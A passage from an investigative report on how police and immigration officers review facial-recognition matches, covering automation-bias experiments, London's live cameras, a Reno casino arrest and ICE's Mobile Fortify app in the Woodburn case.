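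This suggests that an agency might do better to use a good system without human review, but the case is weaker for police searches. Using the system's answers alone in the Hua experiment would have raised accuracy from 78.9 to 92.3 per cent, but half of the pairs showed the same person, and the system labelled nearly all the others "different". In a police search, the reviewer mainly sees faces that the software has put forward as possible matches. Without a reviewer, fewer true matches would be rejected, but every false match would be accepted.

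### Are reviewers better off without the score?

Many police systems show a number beside each candidate. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka tested whether the number changes what people see. They showed 149 American adults a surveillance image of an armed robber and three lookalikes, presumably all innocent. A facial-recognition program had supposedly found the lookalikes. They randomly assigned each lookalike a "biometric confidence score" of 98, 90 or 84.

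On a seven-point scale of resemblance to the robber, people gave the face with a score of 98 an average rating of 4.21, the face with 90 a rating of 3.58 and the face with 84 a rating of 3.20. Because any face could be shown with any score, only the score can explain the difference. This is the clearest evidence that the software's answer changes how alike two faces look, or at least how alike people say they look.

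The scores did not change whom participants picked. Of the 110 who picked somebody, almost exactly a third picked each face. The experiment may understate the effect of a score, because most participants did badly on a later test of what they had read on the screen and so may have barely noticed the scores. The more worrying result for police is that 110 of the 149 participants identified somebody when none of the three faces was the robber's.

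Naser and colleagues also tested the effect of showing similarity percentages on their copies of the Italian police screens. One third of their 180 participants saw no percentages, one third saw them with an explanation, and one third saw them with an instruction to disregard them, which Italian officers sometimes receive too. The percentages had no significant overall effect on accuracy. When faces appeared one at a time and the target was absent, participants picked a stranger from 24 per cent of lists without percentages, 44 per cent with them and 52 per cent when told to ignore them. When faces appeared in a grid, the figures were 31, 30 and 22 per cent. Each of these figures comes from only 20 people, and the difference between layouts was not statistically significant. The test therefore does not show that percentages mislead people, nor does it support telling officers to ignore them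 as a safeguard.

There is also a case for showing scores. A reviewer who sees a score close to the threshold can tell that the software nearly gave the opposite answer, whereas the word "match" makes all matches look equally certain. Mueller and colleagues asked Londoners to judge 160 pairs of faces, of which only 16 showed different people. The participants judged each pair alone and then again with help from real software. In one experiment, 54 people saw the software's similarity score and an explanation of the scale and threshold. In another experiment, 56 people saw only "match" or "mismatch". The two groups were equally accurate, but those who saw no score leaned more towards answering "match" and were overconfident on difficult pairs.

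The software in that study made no errors on the 160 pairs, so the study can't show whether a score helps anyone reject a false match. A score also wouldn't help an officer much if they didn't know the threshold. The "93% match" in the Dillon case came with no scale or threshold, and the detective seems to have treated it as conclusive.

### Looking for details that fit

Reviewers often see other information about candidates alongside their faces and scores. In a second task, Stewart and Kukucka gave each of three candidates a short biography, again at random: one had convictions for similar crimes, one had been in prison when the crime took place, and one had served in the Coast Guard. Participants most often picked the man described as having convictions. A criminal record may be a good reason to investigate someone, but it can't make his face a better match. If it influences the reviewer's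 comparison, the detective who receives the match may count the record a second time, as separate evidence against the suspect.

The effect on how similar the faces looked was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance. The biographies seem to have influenced participants more by giving them a story in which one of the men was the robber than by changing how they saw the faces.

Fingerprint examiners, who have more training than most face reviewers, can be influenced in the same way. Stewart and Kukucka describe an experiment in which examiners changed 17 per cent of their own earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. In another, researchers shuffled the order of fingerprint search results before examiners saw them. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was listed first and more often called it a match, whether or not it was. Extra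 time on a candidate may therefore mean that the examiner already expects him to match, so an agency shouldn't treat it as proof of care.

### What the job adds

Laboratory volunteers do their task once, usually in quiet and without a queue. At work, people short of time are more likely to go along with the software. In the Hua experiment, participants changed their answers on 17.7 per cent of face pairs after a two-second view and 14.8 per cent after ten seconds. They did not accept significantly more of the system's errors when they had less time, but the system made only two errors at each speed, too few to settle the question. An earlier version with easier faces showed no significant effects.

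*COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that people relied more on an algorithm's decision when masks covered part of the faces. Poor police probe images probably have a similar effect, because a reviewer who can't see much in the image has little evidence to check the software's answer against.

When errors are rare, people stop expecting them. Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which participants missed about a quarter of the mismatched pairs of faces when half the pairs were mismatched, and nearly half when only a tenth were. Other researchers have found the same effect in professionals. It matters most where a strict threshold keeps false matches rare, as with a live camera. A reviewer of long candidate lists sees many wrong faces, so the greater risk is probably that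 he expects one of them to be right.

Experience is unlikely to correct this, because police reviewers seldom hear about their mistakes. The novices in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* trusted automated systems more after using one for a face-matching task. A reviewer who never learns that he passed on the wrong man will remember only successes, and his confidence in the software will grow each year on the job.

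Some agencies add more reviewers, such as the two people who approved the examiner's choice of Porcha Woodruff. Howard and colleagues' experiment suggests that extra reviewers add little when they know the earlier answer. Changing the label from "different people" to "same person" raised the acceptance of false matches by 8.7 percentage points when volunteers were told the label came from a computer, and by 8.3 points when they were told it came from a person. The effects were similar even though 18 per cent of those asked said they did not trust other people to identify someone, compared with 8 per cent who said this about computers.

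Phillips and colleagues cite research in which two people who discussed a pair of faces gained about as much accuracy as two people whose separate ratings were averaged. But when managers start from a colleague's conclusion and sign it off, three signatures may represent only one real comparison.

### London's live cameras

In the best-known field study of officers reviewing face matches, Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six trials of live facial recognition by the Metropolitan Police in 2018 and 2019 (*Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*, 2019). When the system gave an alert, officers compared the camera image with the watchlist photograph and decided whether the match was credible enough to stop the person.

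The researchers could assess 42 alerts. Officers rejected 16 and judged 26 credible. Four of those 26 people disappeared into the crowd before anyone could stop them. Officers stopped the other 22 and checked who they were. Eight were the people on the watchlist, and 14 were not.

Officers rejected 38 per cent of the system's alerts, so they did not simply obey it. But nearly two thirds of the people they stopped were the wrong people. The share of false alerts that officers caught is unknown, because nobody checked the identities of those they let pass. It can't have been more than about 53 per cent, since officers caught at most 16 false alerts and missed at least 14. The untrained volunteers in the Homeland Security test did considerably better, though they had sharp photographs, no time limit and no alert that the computer had found somebody.

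Police corrected the error for those 14 people by checking their identity in the street, after a second look at the photographs had failed to catch it. The stop was still a burden on them, because the police had no reason to question them except the alert.

The Metropolitan Police's later figures are very different. In its annual report on live facial recognition for September 2024 to September 2025, the force recorded more than three million faces scanned, about 2,000 alerts, ten of them false, and 962 arrests. It gives the false alert rate as 0.0003 per cent of all faces scanned. An officer responding to an alert needs the rate as a share of alerts, which is about 0.5 per cent, or one in 200. Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, add that when the force examined its false positives, it found that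 only people on wanted lists had been arrested.

Opponents have challenged London's live cameras in court, but these results are the strongest evidence that review by officers can work. The threshold for a match is strict, and an officer speaks to the person before arresting them. A wrongly matched passer-by can show a bank card or driving licence and leave. None of the Americans who spent months in jail had that chance before a judge signed the warrant.

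We can learn less from these figures about the officers' own judgement. The low error rate must be mostly due to the software and its threshold, because officers had only ten known false alerts to catch. If none of those ten led to an arrest, that is reassuring, but the true share of false alerts that lead to arrest could still be as high as 26 per cent (at that rate, ten false alerts would pass without an arrest about one time in 20). The totals also don't show how many people officers stopped because of a false alert, or how many correct alerts they dismissed. An alert can be counted as false only once somebody has established who the person was, which is difficult if officers ignore the alert or lose the person in the crowd. An arrest shows that police had a reason to detain someone, but not how the case ended.

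The system's improvement since the trials also makes people more likely to miss its errors. An officer who worked on the 2018 and 2019 deployments would have seen many false alerts. A successor might see none in a year, and may find it hard to believe the first person who says the system is wrong.

### A casino's match against a driving licence in Reno

In September 2023, security staff at the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, stopped Jason Killinger as he was leaving because the casino's facial-recognition system had matched him to a man banned for falling asleep on the premises. Killinger had several identity documents with him, including a driving licence in his own name, but showing his documents didn't help him.

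Richard Jager, the police officer who answered the call, was new to the job. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that he phoned his supervisor, Sergeant Carl DeSantis, because the documents contradicted the match. DeSantis told him to arrest Killinger so that the police could identify him by searching a regional database for his fingerprints. Killinger spent several hours in handcuffs and says he needed medical treatment for his shoulder.

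Fingerprints could settle the question because they don't depend on resemblance, but the officers arrested Killinger to get evidence they should have had before arresting him. His government licence conflicted with the match from the casino's camera, and Jager tried to explain away the licence instead of doubting the match. His theory that someone at the licensing department had conspired with Killinger is an extreme example of making the details fit. Once he had accepted it, a genuine licence no longer counted as evidence against the match. More documents would not have helped Killinger, because the theory could have explained those too.

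Jager learned to defer to the system at work, from colleagues and from a long series of arrests after which, as far as he knew, nothing had gone wrong. He said he had made such arrests before, up to hundreds of times. He testified that by custom and policy Reno police accepted facial-recognition matches from reputable businesses as a means of identification, but the department had no policy on the technology. The city's lawyers have suggested in court filings that officers considered the casino's software "so reliable" that they asked the casino to help identify suspects with it.

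On 22 January 2026 Jager testified under oath before trial. According to the amended complaint, he took full responsibility and said that the arrest should never have happened, because a match of this kind required corroboration and there was none. He has since attended a training session on facial recognition and says he would decide differently now. Killinger's lawyers wrote the complaint and select what helps their client, but an officer has little to gain from such an admission. In late March the judge, Miranda Du, allowed Killinger to add the city as a defendant because of its training. The casino had already settled with Killinger.

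Blaming only Jager would suit his department, which had given him neither a policy nor training. He took his doubts to DeSantis, who was supposed to resolve them but had not seen the faces. DeSantis's advice turned a contradiction that should have ended the matter into a reason for an arrest.

### Judging the faces before seeing the score

The most direct remedy is to have reviewers compare the faces before they learn what the software concluded. Some fingerprint examiners have proposed removing the score and shuffling the candidate list. For faces, an agency would also have to remove names and criminal records, and have reviewers note the visible features of the probe image before seeing any candidate.

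The experiments give a rough idea of how much blind review helps. In Howard and colleagues' study, people accepted 19 per cent of false matches when they saw no label and 25 per cent when told "same person". In Fysh and Bindemann's second experiment, students accepted 31 per cent when the label was "unresolved" and 52 per cent when it was a false "same". By these figures, blind review would stop about 6 to 21 more of every 100 false matches that reached a reviewer. That is worthwhile for a change that costs almost nothing, but most false matches that get past a reviewer do so because the faces really are alike, which hiding the score can't change.

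A reviewer who judges before seeing the software's answer can still be swayed by it if he is allowed to revise his judgement afterwards. The participants in the Hua experiment all judged first, and many then gave up correct answers. An agency would have to keep the first judgement and send any disagreement with the software to somebody who knows neither answer. Otherwise a reviewer who learns that the software's score is 98 will change his answer to match, and the file will show that he and the software agreed.

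Even then, the review is only partly blind, because the reviewer knows that the software chose every face on the list as a possible match. An officer whose phone has just given an alert knows the software's full answer.

### Planting false matches

An agency could address both problems by mixing known mismatches in with the software's matches. Airport security services do something similar when they add images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage to keep screeners alert. If a reviewer knows that some of the matches on his screen were planted, he can no longer take a face's appearance there as a sign that the software rated it a likely match.

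The evidence that planting false matches would help people who compare faces is indirect. Papesh and Goldinger's participants missed fewer pairs of different people when such pairs were common. Fysh and Bindemann's students were most misled after a long run of correct labels, although the difference from the students who were checking labels was not statistically significant. Planting false matches often might also make reviewers more suspicious of every match, so that they reject more true ones. An agency should therefore also plant some difficult true matches, and count both the false matches that reviewers accept and the true matches they reject.

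Planting false matches among ordinary cases would at least measure how well the check works, which few agencies can learn from the ordinary cases alone. The test needs enough plants to reveal a reviewer's errors. A reviewer who accepts 21 per cent of false matches, the rate in the strictest band of the Homeland Security test, has a 31 per cent chance of rejecting all the plants if there are five, but less than a 1 per cent chance if there are 20. The plants must also be close lookalikes from a large gallery, because rejecting obvious strangers shows very little about a reviewer's ability to catch false matches.

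### Writing down the reasons

Agencies could also require reviewers to record why they agree with a match. Reviewers who have to explain their decision may notice that they have no reason beyond the score. But people are good at finding reasons for what they already believe. Jager, for example, had a reason for ignoring a driving licence. More effort doesn't guarantee a more accurate decision either. In Naser and colleagues' experiment, participants who opened more side-by-side comparisons picked more wrong faces, possibly because people who were struggling compared more often.

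Mueller and colleagues found that participants had only weak insight into how well they were doing, so a confident explanation deserves little extra weight. When the reviewer writes his explanation probably matters more than how long it is. An explanation written before he sees the software's score records what he noticed in the faces, but if he writes it afterwards, he may be defending the score.

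The form could also include spaces for the differences between the two faces and for the fact that would most quickly show that they belong to different people. In Reno, that fact was a licence in a different name. A form can't make an officer accept a licence as genuine, but a supervisor who had to sign beneath the words "carries government identification in a different name" might have hesitated before recommending an arrest.

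## How did a phone app come to be treated as proof of immigration status?

Since May 2025, officers of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) have had a face-search app called Mobile Fortify on their phones. When an officer photographs someone in the street or in a car, the app may show a name, a nationality and whether an immigration judge has ordered that person's deportation. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which polices the borders, developed the app and also uses it. Both agencies belong to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight* reports that DHS describes CBP as a technical service provider to ICE.

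The public learned of the app, Mobile Fortify, only through leaked emails and documents, according to Jay Stanley of the ACLU. In one email, quoted in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* (2025), ICE told its deportation staff to use the app to "identify people whose identity ICE officers do not know". In its privacy threshold analysis, the first step in any DHS privacy assessment, DHS instead wrote that officers would use the app to "verify identity", according to Raw Story's *'Frightening': DHS says people can't refuse scanning by ICE's facial recognition app*. Verifying an identity is normally a one-to-one comparison, but Mobile Fortify runs a one-to-many search, which is what the email describes.

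### What the officer's screen shows

According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's summary of the privacy analysis, the app first sends the officer's photograph of a person to CBP's Traveler Verification Service, a system for checking travellers' faces. If that search finds no match, the officer can photograph the person's fingers, and the app compares the prints with IDENT, the US government's largest store of biometric records.

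This procedure prompts the officer to take fingerprints, a stronger check than the face search, only when the search finds no match. If the person the app named has fingerprints on file, a print could also expose a false match, because two people who look alike have different fingerprints.

The technology site 404 Media obtained details from the app's user manuals. According to its article *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*, the results include a person's name, date of birth, nationality, "alien number" (the number on their immigration file) and any immigration judge's decision that they should be deported. *Mobile Fortify* (2026), a guide by Just Futures Law, a legal group that opposes the app, also lists "possible citizenship status" and "possible visa overstay status". If nothing matches, the officer sees no further information about the person.

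The items in the guide include neither a similarity score nor a row of alternative faces. An officer who sees neither can't tell a close match from a marginal one, or know whether somebody else scored almost as high. However, the app does not always present its result as certain. In an Oregon case, an officer testified that it had returned only a "similar person".

The Japanese company NEC supplies the matching technology. NEC had a low miss rate in NIST's tests, but that rate doesn't show which version the app runs or how high a match score must be before an officer sees a name.

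### Whose faces are in the gallery?

The images come mostly from people's dealings with the government. Just Futures Law lists passport and visa photographs, pictures taken at airports and border crossings, and pictures of people who joined fast-track schemes such as Global Entry. The gallery therefore includes many American citizens. It doesn't include a man who crossed the border unseen and whom no official has photographed since, or a citizen who has never applied for a passport or left the country. If the app works correctly, it returns "no match" for both of them, so that result is not evidence that someone is in the country illegally.

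Any match for either man would be false, and the size of the gallery makes the risk of a false match hard to control. At a false match rate of one in a million, a search of 200 million images would return about 200 false matches on average. The rate would have to be about one in 20 billion for a person with no picture in the gallery to face only a 1 per cent risk of a false match. Both figures assume that the app compares the face with every image independently. Counting images also somewhat overstates the number of people, since a frequent traveller may have several pictures.

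The app may show details for far fewer people. DHS wrote that an officer would see biographical information if the face matched a photograph on the "Fortify the Border Hotlist", but it did not say who is on that list. If the hotlist held a million people, and the app showed details only for them, a false match rate of one in 100 million would be enough to keep the risk at 1 per cent. The app's safety depends heavily on which of these two searches it runs, but Just Futures Law could not establish whether officers see details for anyone who matches or only for people with an immigration violation or a deportation order.

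WIRED reported that ICE had used the app 100,000 times by early February 2026. That is roughly 370 scans a day since May 2025. If a hypothetical 1 per cent of those scans had returned the wrong person, officers would have seen 1,000 wrong names.

### The right person and the wrong status

An officer who sees "deportation order" beneath a face has to conclude that the face belongs to that record, and that the record correctly states the person's current status, before he can apply the label to the person he has stopped. Face recognition is evidence only that the face matches the record. Even a perfect algorithm would not make a ten-year-old file entry more reliable.

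Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of matches find the right person and 90% of records are up to date. About 86 of every 100 matches would then give the officer current information about the right person. Flawless matching would raise that to 90, and the department would have to correct its records to raise it further.

Immigration records go out of date as people's status changes. A woman might arrive on a student visa, marry, become a permanent resident and later take citizenship, and an official may photograph her at each step. If the app matches her face to her visa photograph and that record was never updated, the officer sees her real name next to a status that is years out of date. Similarly, a file may show that someone overstayed a visa but not that they later applied successfully to stay.

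Sworn testimony in Oregon suggests that such records are a problem. ICE officers there also used an app called Elite, which mapped where people with an "immigration nexus" were thought to live. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* reports that a nexus could mean little more than an earlier contact with the immigration authorities, and that the term covered people who had immigrated lawfully and become citizens. According to the testimony, leads from Elite were, "generally speaking", "not accurate". Elite is not a face-recognition tool, so the testimony does not measure Mobile Fortify's errors, but it does show what can happen when officers treat a record of past contact as a sign of current status.

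An officer can see an accurate record and still be wrong about what it allows him to do. In October 2025, ICE agents in Oregon stopped a van taking workers to a holly farm and detained a woman identified in court papers as MLGG. She had been ordered removed in 2017, when she was 14. OPB's *Five farmworkers released after Woodburn ICE detentions deemed unlawful* (2025) reports that Judge Ann Aiken ordered her release in December because the 90-day removal period that followed the order had expired long before. The government also argued that she had admitted to having no status, which she denied. OPB's account does not link her detention to a face scan. But even if an agent had scanned her and the app had correctly displayed the 2017 order, that order would not have given him a lawful basis for holding her.

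### Who called a match "definitive"?

Bennie Thompson, the leading Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, told 404 Media that ICE officials consider an apparent match in the app a "definitive" determination of a person's immigration status. By his account, an officer may ignore evidence of American citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app indicates that the person is not a citizen.

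This claim is second-hand. Thompson, a critic of the practice, was relating what officials had told him. Later accounts often leave him out. 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* says ICE told lawmakers this, and Just Futures Law writes that ICE officials "have stated" it. Both appear to repeat Thompson's account rather than confirm it separately. As a member of Congress who oversees the department, Thompson is a serious source for what its officials told him, but his statement isn't a written instruction to officers, and it can't show how often officers have disregarded a birth certificate.

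The department's published statements are more cautious and less informative. Its privacy analysis refers to verifying identity, which is narrower than determining immigration status. When asked in October 2025 about ICE's use of facial recognition, the department neither accepted nor disputed what Thompson reported, replying that "DHS is not going to confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods."

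ICE would have some reason not to treat a birth certificate as conclusive. It has no photograph, so it can't show that the person holding it is the person it names, and someone facing deportation has a motive to borrow or forge one. A photograph taken by a consular official may be better evidence of identity. But the certificate and the match conflict, so at least one of them is wrong or the record is out of date. An officer could take fingerprints, ask where the certificate was issued or have a colleague check the register of births. An officer who follows a rule that the match always prevails won't do any of these things, and the rule would do most harm to citizens whose records are wrong.

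A rule like that would also remove the safeguard that seems to have worked in London, where people could correct a false alert by showing identification. In Reno, the officer who arrested Jason Killinger had to invent a conspiracy to explain away his driving licence, which he would not have needed to do if his agency had told him to ignore documents that contradicted a match.

### Two scans in Woodburn

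The best evidence of how officers use the app comes from the lawsuit M-J-M-A- v. Wamsley. The initials are those of a woman, originally from Mexico and living in Oregon, whom ICE arrested in Woodburn, Oregon, on 30 October 2025. Federal judge Mustafa Kasubhai heard testimony from the officers and described the operation in an opinion of 27 February 2026, which Biometric Update covers at length.

ICE's Portland field office had sent the team to an apartment complex based on what it called intelligence. In a group chat, an officer described the site as "target rich", meaning that several vehicles there belonged to people with a criminal record or an immigration nexus. Agents read number plates at random to a colleague, who looked them up. They saw a man get into a white van, ran the plate and concluded that the van's owner was on a list of targets. They followed the van without confirming who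 was driving it.

After the stop, an officer photographed M-J-M-A- and searched for her face with Mobile Fortify. The app returned a "similar person". The officer testified that he or she "wasn't sure if it was her or not". A second image search returned a different person.

The scans matched the woman to two different people, so at least one result was wrong. 404 Media, which obtained testimony about the scans from a CBP official, reports that both names were incorrect. The results suggest that the app either always returns the nearest face or uses a low threshold for a match, because either setting would produce this pattern for someone who isn't in the gallery. A threshold strict enough for a gallery of 200 million would more likely have produced no match for her. Poor pictures may also have contributed, since an officer taking a photograph during an arrest has little control over the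 light or the angle of the face.

Kasubhai observed that the officers knew only that she was a possible match to people whose photographs were already in the system. In his view, only fingerprinting would have made them certain who she was. Her fingerprints could have tied her to a particular record, if she had one, but they could not have shown that the record was current.

Unlike in Thompson's account, the officers do not seem to have regarded the app's answer as definitive. The officer who used it had doubts and said so in court, but ICE still took M-J-M-A- to a detention centre in Tacoma, Washington, the same day. In the experiments on automation bias, people gave up a correct judgement because a machine disagreed with them. In Woodburn, the arrest went ahead as it might have after a clear match, even though the search had failed to establish who she was. An agency can call such a scan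 an identity check only if some result would lead officers to let the person go.

### What the court decided, and what it left alone

On the day of her arrest, M-J-M-A-'s lawyers filed a petition for habeas corpus, which asks a court to review whether a detention is lawful. On 1 November they asked for her immediate release. ICE released her, and she was back in Oregon by a hearing on 4 November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*. The case continued because she and a man whom ICE had arrested on 14 October as he came home from work wanted to stop the same thing from happening to others.

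M-J-M-A-'s lawyers mainly challenged how ICE made arrests in Oregon, rather than facial recognition. Under federal immigration law, an officer may arrest someone without a warrant only if there is reason to believe that the person is in the country unlawfully and is likely to escape before the officer can get a warrant. Courts treat "reason to believe" as equivalent to probable cause, and a federal decision from Colorado (reproduced by FindLaw) quotes an earlier court's remark that the escape requirement "is not mere verbiage". The lawyers said that ICE in Oregon was making arrests without considering whether people were likely to escape, under a practice of "arrest first, justify later".

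ICE denied any such pattern, according to Dinan (2026), a reporter for The Washington Times. The government's lawyers also argued that a memo from late January 2026 settled the matter. In it, Todd Lyons, the acting director of ICE, told agents to decide and record for every arrest without a warrant whether the person was likely to escape. Kasubhai was not persuaded that officers were doing what the memo said. He found that they asked people few questions before arresting them, so they could not have assessed each person individually. He also rejected the team's later suggestion that the van might have been involved in smuggling or trafficking, calling it unfounded and a pretext.

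The judge first ruled on 4 February and gave his full reasons on 27 February. He wrote that an arrest must rest on what the officers already knew when they made it, and that this information must be "particular to the person to be arrested", as quoted in Bloomberg Tax's *Warrantless Immigration Arrests, Detention Blocked in Oregon* (2026). Until the case is over, immigration officers in Oregon may not make a civil arrest without a warrant unless the arresting agent first finds probable cause that the person is likely to escape. The government must also report every 30 days on such arrests and the circumstances of each. The order protects everyone ICE has arrested in Oregon without this assessment since 28 September 2025, and anyone it arrests that way in future. The government appealed on 6 April.

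The ruling is preliminary, which means that the judge thought the plaintiffs likely to win, and it applies only in Oregon. It doesn't forbid officers to use Mobile Fortify or set a standard for how good a match must be, but its indirect effect on the app is considerable. Before arresting someone without a warrant, officers must establish that this particular person would disappear before they could obtain one. That will be true of some people stopped in a van, but even a correct match to a correct record doesn't show whether it is true of someone with a job, a home and children at a local school.

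### When officers scan American citizens

DHS acknowledged in its privacy analysis that an agent might photograph a citizen or a lawful permanent resident, according to IBTimes UK's *ICE Facial Recognition Tech*. ICE "does not provide the opportunity for individuals to decline or consent" to a scan. The department records where the officer took the photograph and keeps the photograph for 15 years, whether or not it matches anything. 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App* also reports the 15-year period. In a letter published by the privacy organisation EPIC (2025), a coalition objected that ICE had not carried out a full privacy impact assessment specifically for the app.

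In the best-documented case, agents stopped a man named Gutiérrez, a citizen of Mexican descent, and scanned his face. IBTimes UK found no clear reason for the stop apart from his appearance. The agents had already chosen him when they took out the phone, so the app did not cause the stop. Just Futures Law cites a report, apparently about the same case, in which the app indicated to agents that the person they scanned was a citizen. If it is the same case, the scan worked as the agency would want and may have ended the encounter sooner. It also made a citizen's freedom to leave depend on whether the government had a good photograph of him.

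In another encounter, ICE officers surrounded a driver who told them he was an American citizen. One replied that they had to verify that, and another asked the man to take off his hat so that the scan would be quicker. Here too, the officers stopped the man before scanning his face. Using the app to check his answer was reasonable if they already had a lawful reason to hold him, but a match could not provide that reason afterwards.

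Other citizens have had trouble because the software apparently recognised them correctly. Just Futures Law cites reports of people who lost their fast-track privileges at airports shortly after agents scanned them, including a protester who said her Global Entry membership was revoked. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove one. Public radio reporters have also described agents approaching observers of their operations and addressing them by name. More accurate matching would make both practices easier.

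None of these encounters shows officers detaining a citizen because Mobile Fortify wrongly matched him to a deportable person. Biometric Update writes that the government's methods have swept up citizens and visa holders, but it attributes this to the methods as a whole, including the maps and plate checks. The lack of a proven case is less reassuring here than in criminal cases, where a warrant or charge may mention the search. A citizen held for an hour and released may never learn what was on the officer's screen. The next section examines whether anyone records it.

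### Fewer people between the match and the arrest

In the Dillon case, a sergeant, a detective, a restaurant manager and a judge each had a chance to stop the error, and the detective had months to do so. With Mobile Fortify, one officer may take the picture, read the result and make the arrest within minutes. That officer is also the only person who reviews the match, so no one compares the two faces without already knowing the result, and no one away from the scene asks what other evidence supports it.

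The officer has an advantage over the detective because the person is standing in front of him. He can ask for a name, look for a scar or take a second photograph, and in Woodburn the second search showed that the first was unreliable. But the Australian passport officers described earlier also had the person in front of them, and they still accepted photographs of somebody else, even though they had no reason to prefer one answer.

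ICE officers may have such a reason. One agent testified in the Oregon case that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day, and Stephen Miller, the president's homeland security adviser, has publicly given a national target of 3,000. An officer with a quota gives up a possible arrest each time he lets a doubtful match go, but he faces little consequence if he detains the wrong person and somebody else discovers the mistake in Tacoma. There is no evidence that the officer who scanned M-J-M-A- was thinking about a target, but a target rewards the decision to detain, which the app's answer already makes easier.

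A person whom the app misidentifies also has fewer ways to prove the error than a wrongly accused suspect. Angela Lipps could use her bank records to show that she had been far from the crime. An alibi doesn't help against an immigration match, because the officer isn't investigating an event at a particular time and place. The person can only prove who he is and what status he has, using fingerprints, documents and up-to-date files. If officers may disregard documents, as Thompson reports, a wrongly matched citizen loses his closest substitute for an alibi.

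Judges also get involved later than they do when police get a warrant first. M-J-M-A- was in custody before any judge knew that the app had returned two people. Even a warrant might not have involved a judge, because immigration agency officials issue the warrants for civil immigration arrests. The officers in her case had to explain their match in court because her lawyers filed a petition within hours. Many people whom ICE detains have no lawyer, and a later section covers their remedies.

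### From federal agents to local police

DHS has not withdrawn the app despite opposition. In September 2025, nine Democratic senators asked ICE to stop using it, and Illinois and Chicago have sued the department over it. WIRED reported in February 2026 that the app could not verify who people were, and that DHS had approved it after dismantling the department's central privacy reviews and removing department-wide limits on face recognition.

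By June 2026 the department was extending this kind of search to more officers. A further privacy analysis describes the ICE Task Force Module, an app for local police forces that carry out immigration enforcement under 287(g) agreements with ICE. According to the analysis, the module had been in operation since September 2025. Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement* reports that officers use it to check people against a "targeting hotlist", and that each photograph includes the location where the officer took it. According to Biometric Update, the module is probably Mobile Fortify under another name, and more than 1,000 agencies could receive it.

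DHS also wants to merge its biometric systems into one, so that an officer could search for faces, fingerprints and irises across all its agencies. The plan, which WIRED described in February, covers both identity checks and investigative searches. The merged system could prevent errors like those in Woodburn if officers had to confirm a face match with a fingerprint. Without that requirement, a larger face gallery would contain more potential lookalikes for each person scanned, and the department would have to raise its match threshold to compensate.

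CBP tried a different design in Mobile Identify, an app for local police that it launched in November 2025 and that has since disappeared from Google's app store. After a scan, the officer reportedly saw no detailed record, only an instruction to contact ICE or let the person go. This design has the benefit of keeping private information from local police. But it gives the officer no photograph to compare with the person's face and no date that might show the record is old, so he can't check the match or the immigration status before he acts.

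## Is there a record of which tool made the identification?

The two conflicting scans of M-J-M-A- in Woodburn emerged in court. A person whose case never reaches court relies on the officers' report to learn about a face search. If they left the search out, he may not know it happened, and so has no reason to ask how they ran it.

### What someone else would need to test the match

On 29 November 2019, a man pistol-whipped a shop employee in West New York, New Jersey, and left with $8,950. A state police investigator ran a facial-recognition search on a still from security footage, found no match and offered to try again with a better picture. Detectives instead sent the raw footage to the New York Police Department (NYPD). A detective there took his own still and named Francisco Arteaga, whose mug shot was on file from earlier convictions, as a "possible match". Two employees then picked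 Arteaga from photo lineups. One of them hadn't been there during the robbery, but thought the robber in the footage was a man she had seen in the shop before.

*State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (New Jersey Appellate Division, 2023) lists the 13 items that Arteaga's lawyer requested from prosecutors about the search. These items cover much of the table below, which adds the threshold, the unsuccessful searches and the evidence police had before they searched.

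| What the file should contain | What a challenger could show with it |
|---|---|
| The original probe image and every edited version | The face was too small, dark or turned away for a reliable search, or an analyst had altered it |
| The software's name and version | How often that version makes errors, and for whom |
| The gallery, its size and the date of the search | Whether the culprit could have been in it, and how many lookalikes to expect |
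| The threshold and the scale of the scores | Whether the software reported a match or only returned the nearest faces |
| The full candidate list with scores | Somebody else ranked higher or deserved investigation |
| Searches that found nobody | Police kept searching until they got a name |
| The reviewer's name, training and reasons | Whether he compared the faces or just accepted the result |
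| The evidence police had before the search | Which of the later evidence is independent of the match |

The failed New Jersey search doesn't clear Arteaga, who came from Queens and may not have been in that gallery. But each additional gallery brings its own false matches, so a detective who searches one gallery after another is more likely to end up with a lookalike than the last search alone would suggest.

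A candidate list can help the prosecution or the defense. In an Ohio assault case, the Clearview results included a photograph of the basketball player Michael Jordan and a cartoon of a Black man. The company's chief legal officer said that the first two results showed the perpetrator, who later pleaded guilty. A court would need the similarity scores to judge how far the first two results stood out from the rest.

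Two of Arteaga's 13 items, the source code and a list of the "nodal points" that the software measures on a face, are probably less useful than they sound. Nodal points suit early programs better than current ones. A neural network learns its own features, so its code shows little about which faces it confuses. An expert would learn more by running the same probe through the same version against the same gallery, then testing that version on other people whose identities are known. This is possible only if police kept the probe and recorded the version and date, because galleries grow and suppliers replace their software.

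### What police wrote instead

*Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (Washington Post, October 2024) compared police departments' internal search records with what defendants and courts had seen. Reporters requested records from more than 100 departments that had publicly acknowledged using the technology. More than 40 supplied data, and 30 of those supplied incident reports and warrants, covering more than 1,000 investigations over four years. The reporters checked court files and contacted defendants or their lawyers where they could. The vast majority of those they reached hadn't known about the search.

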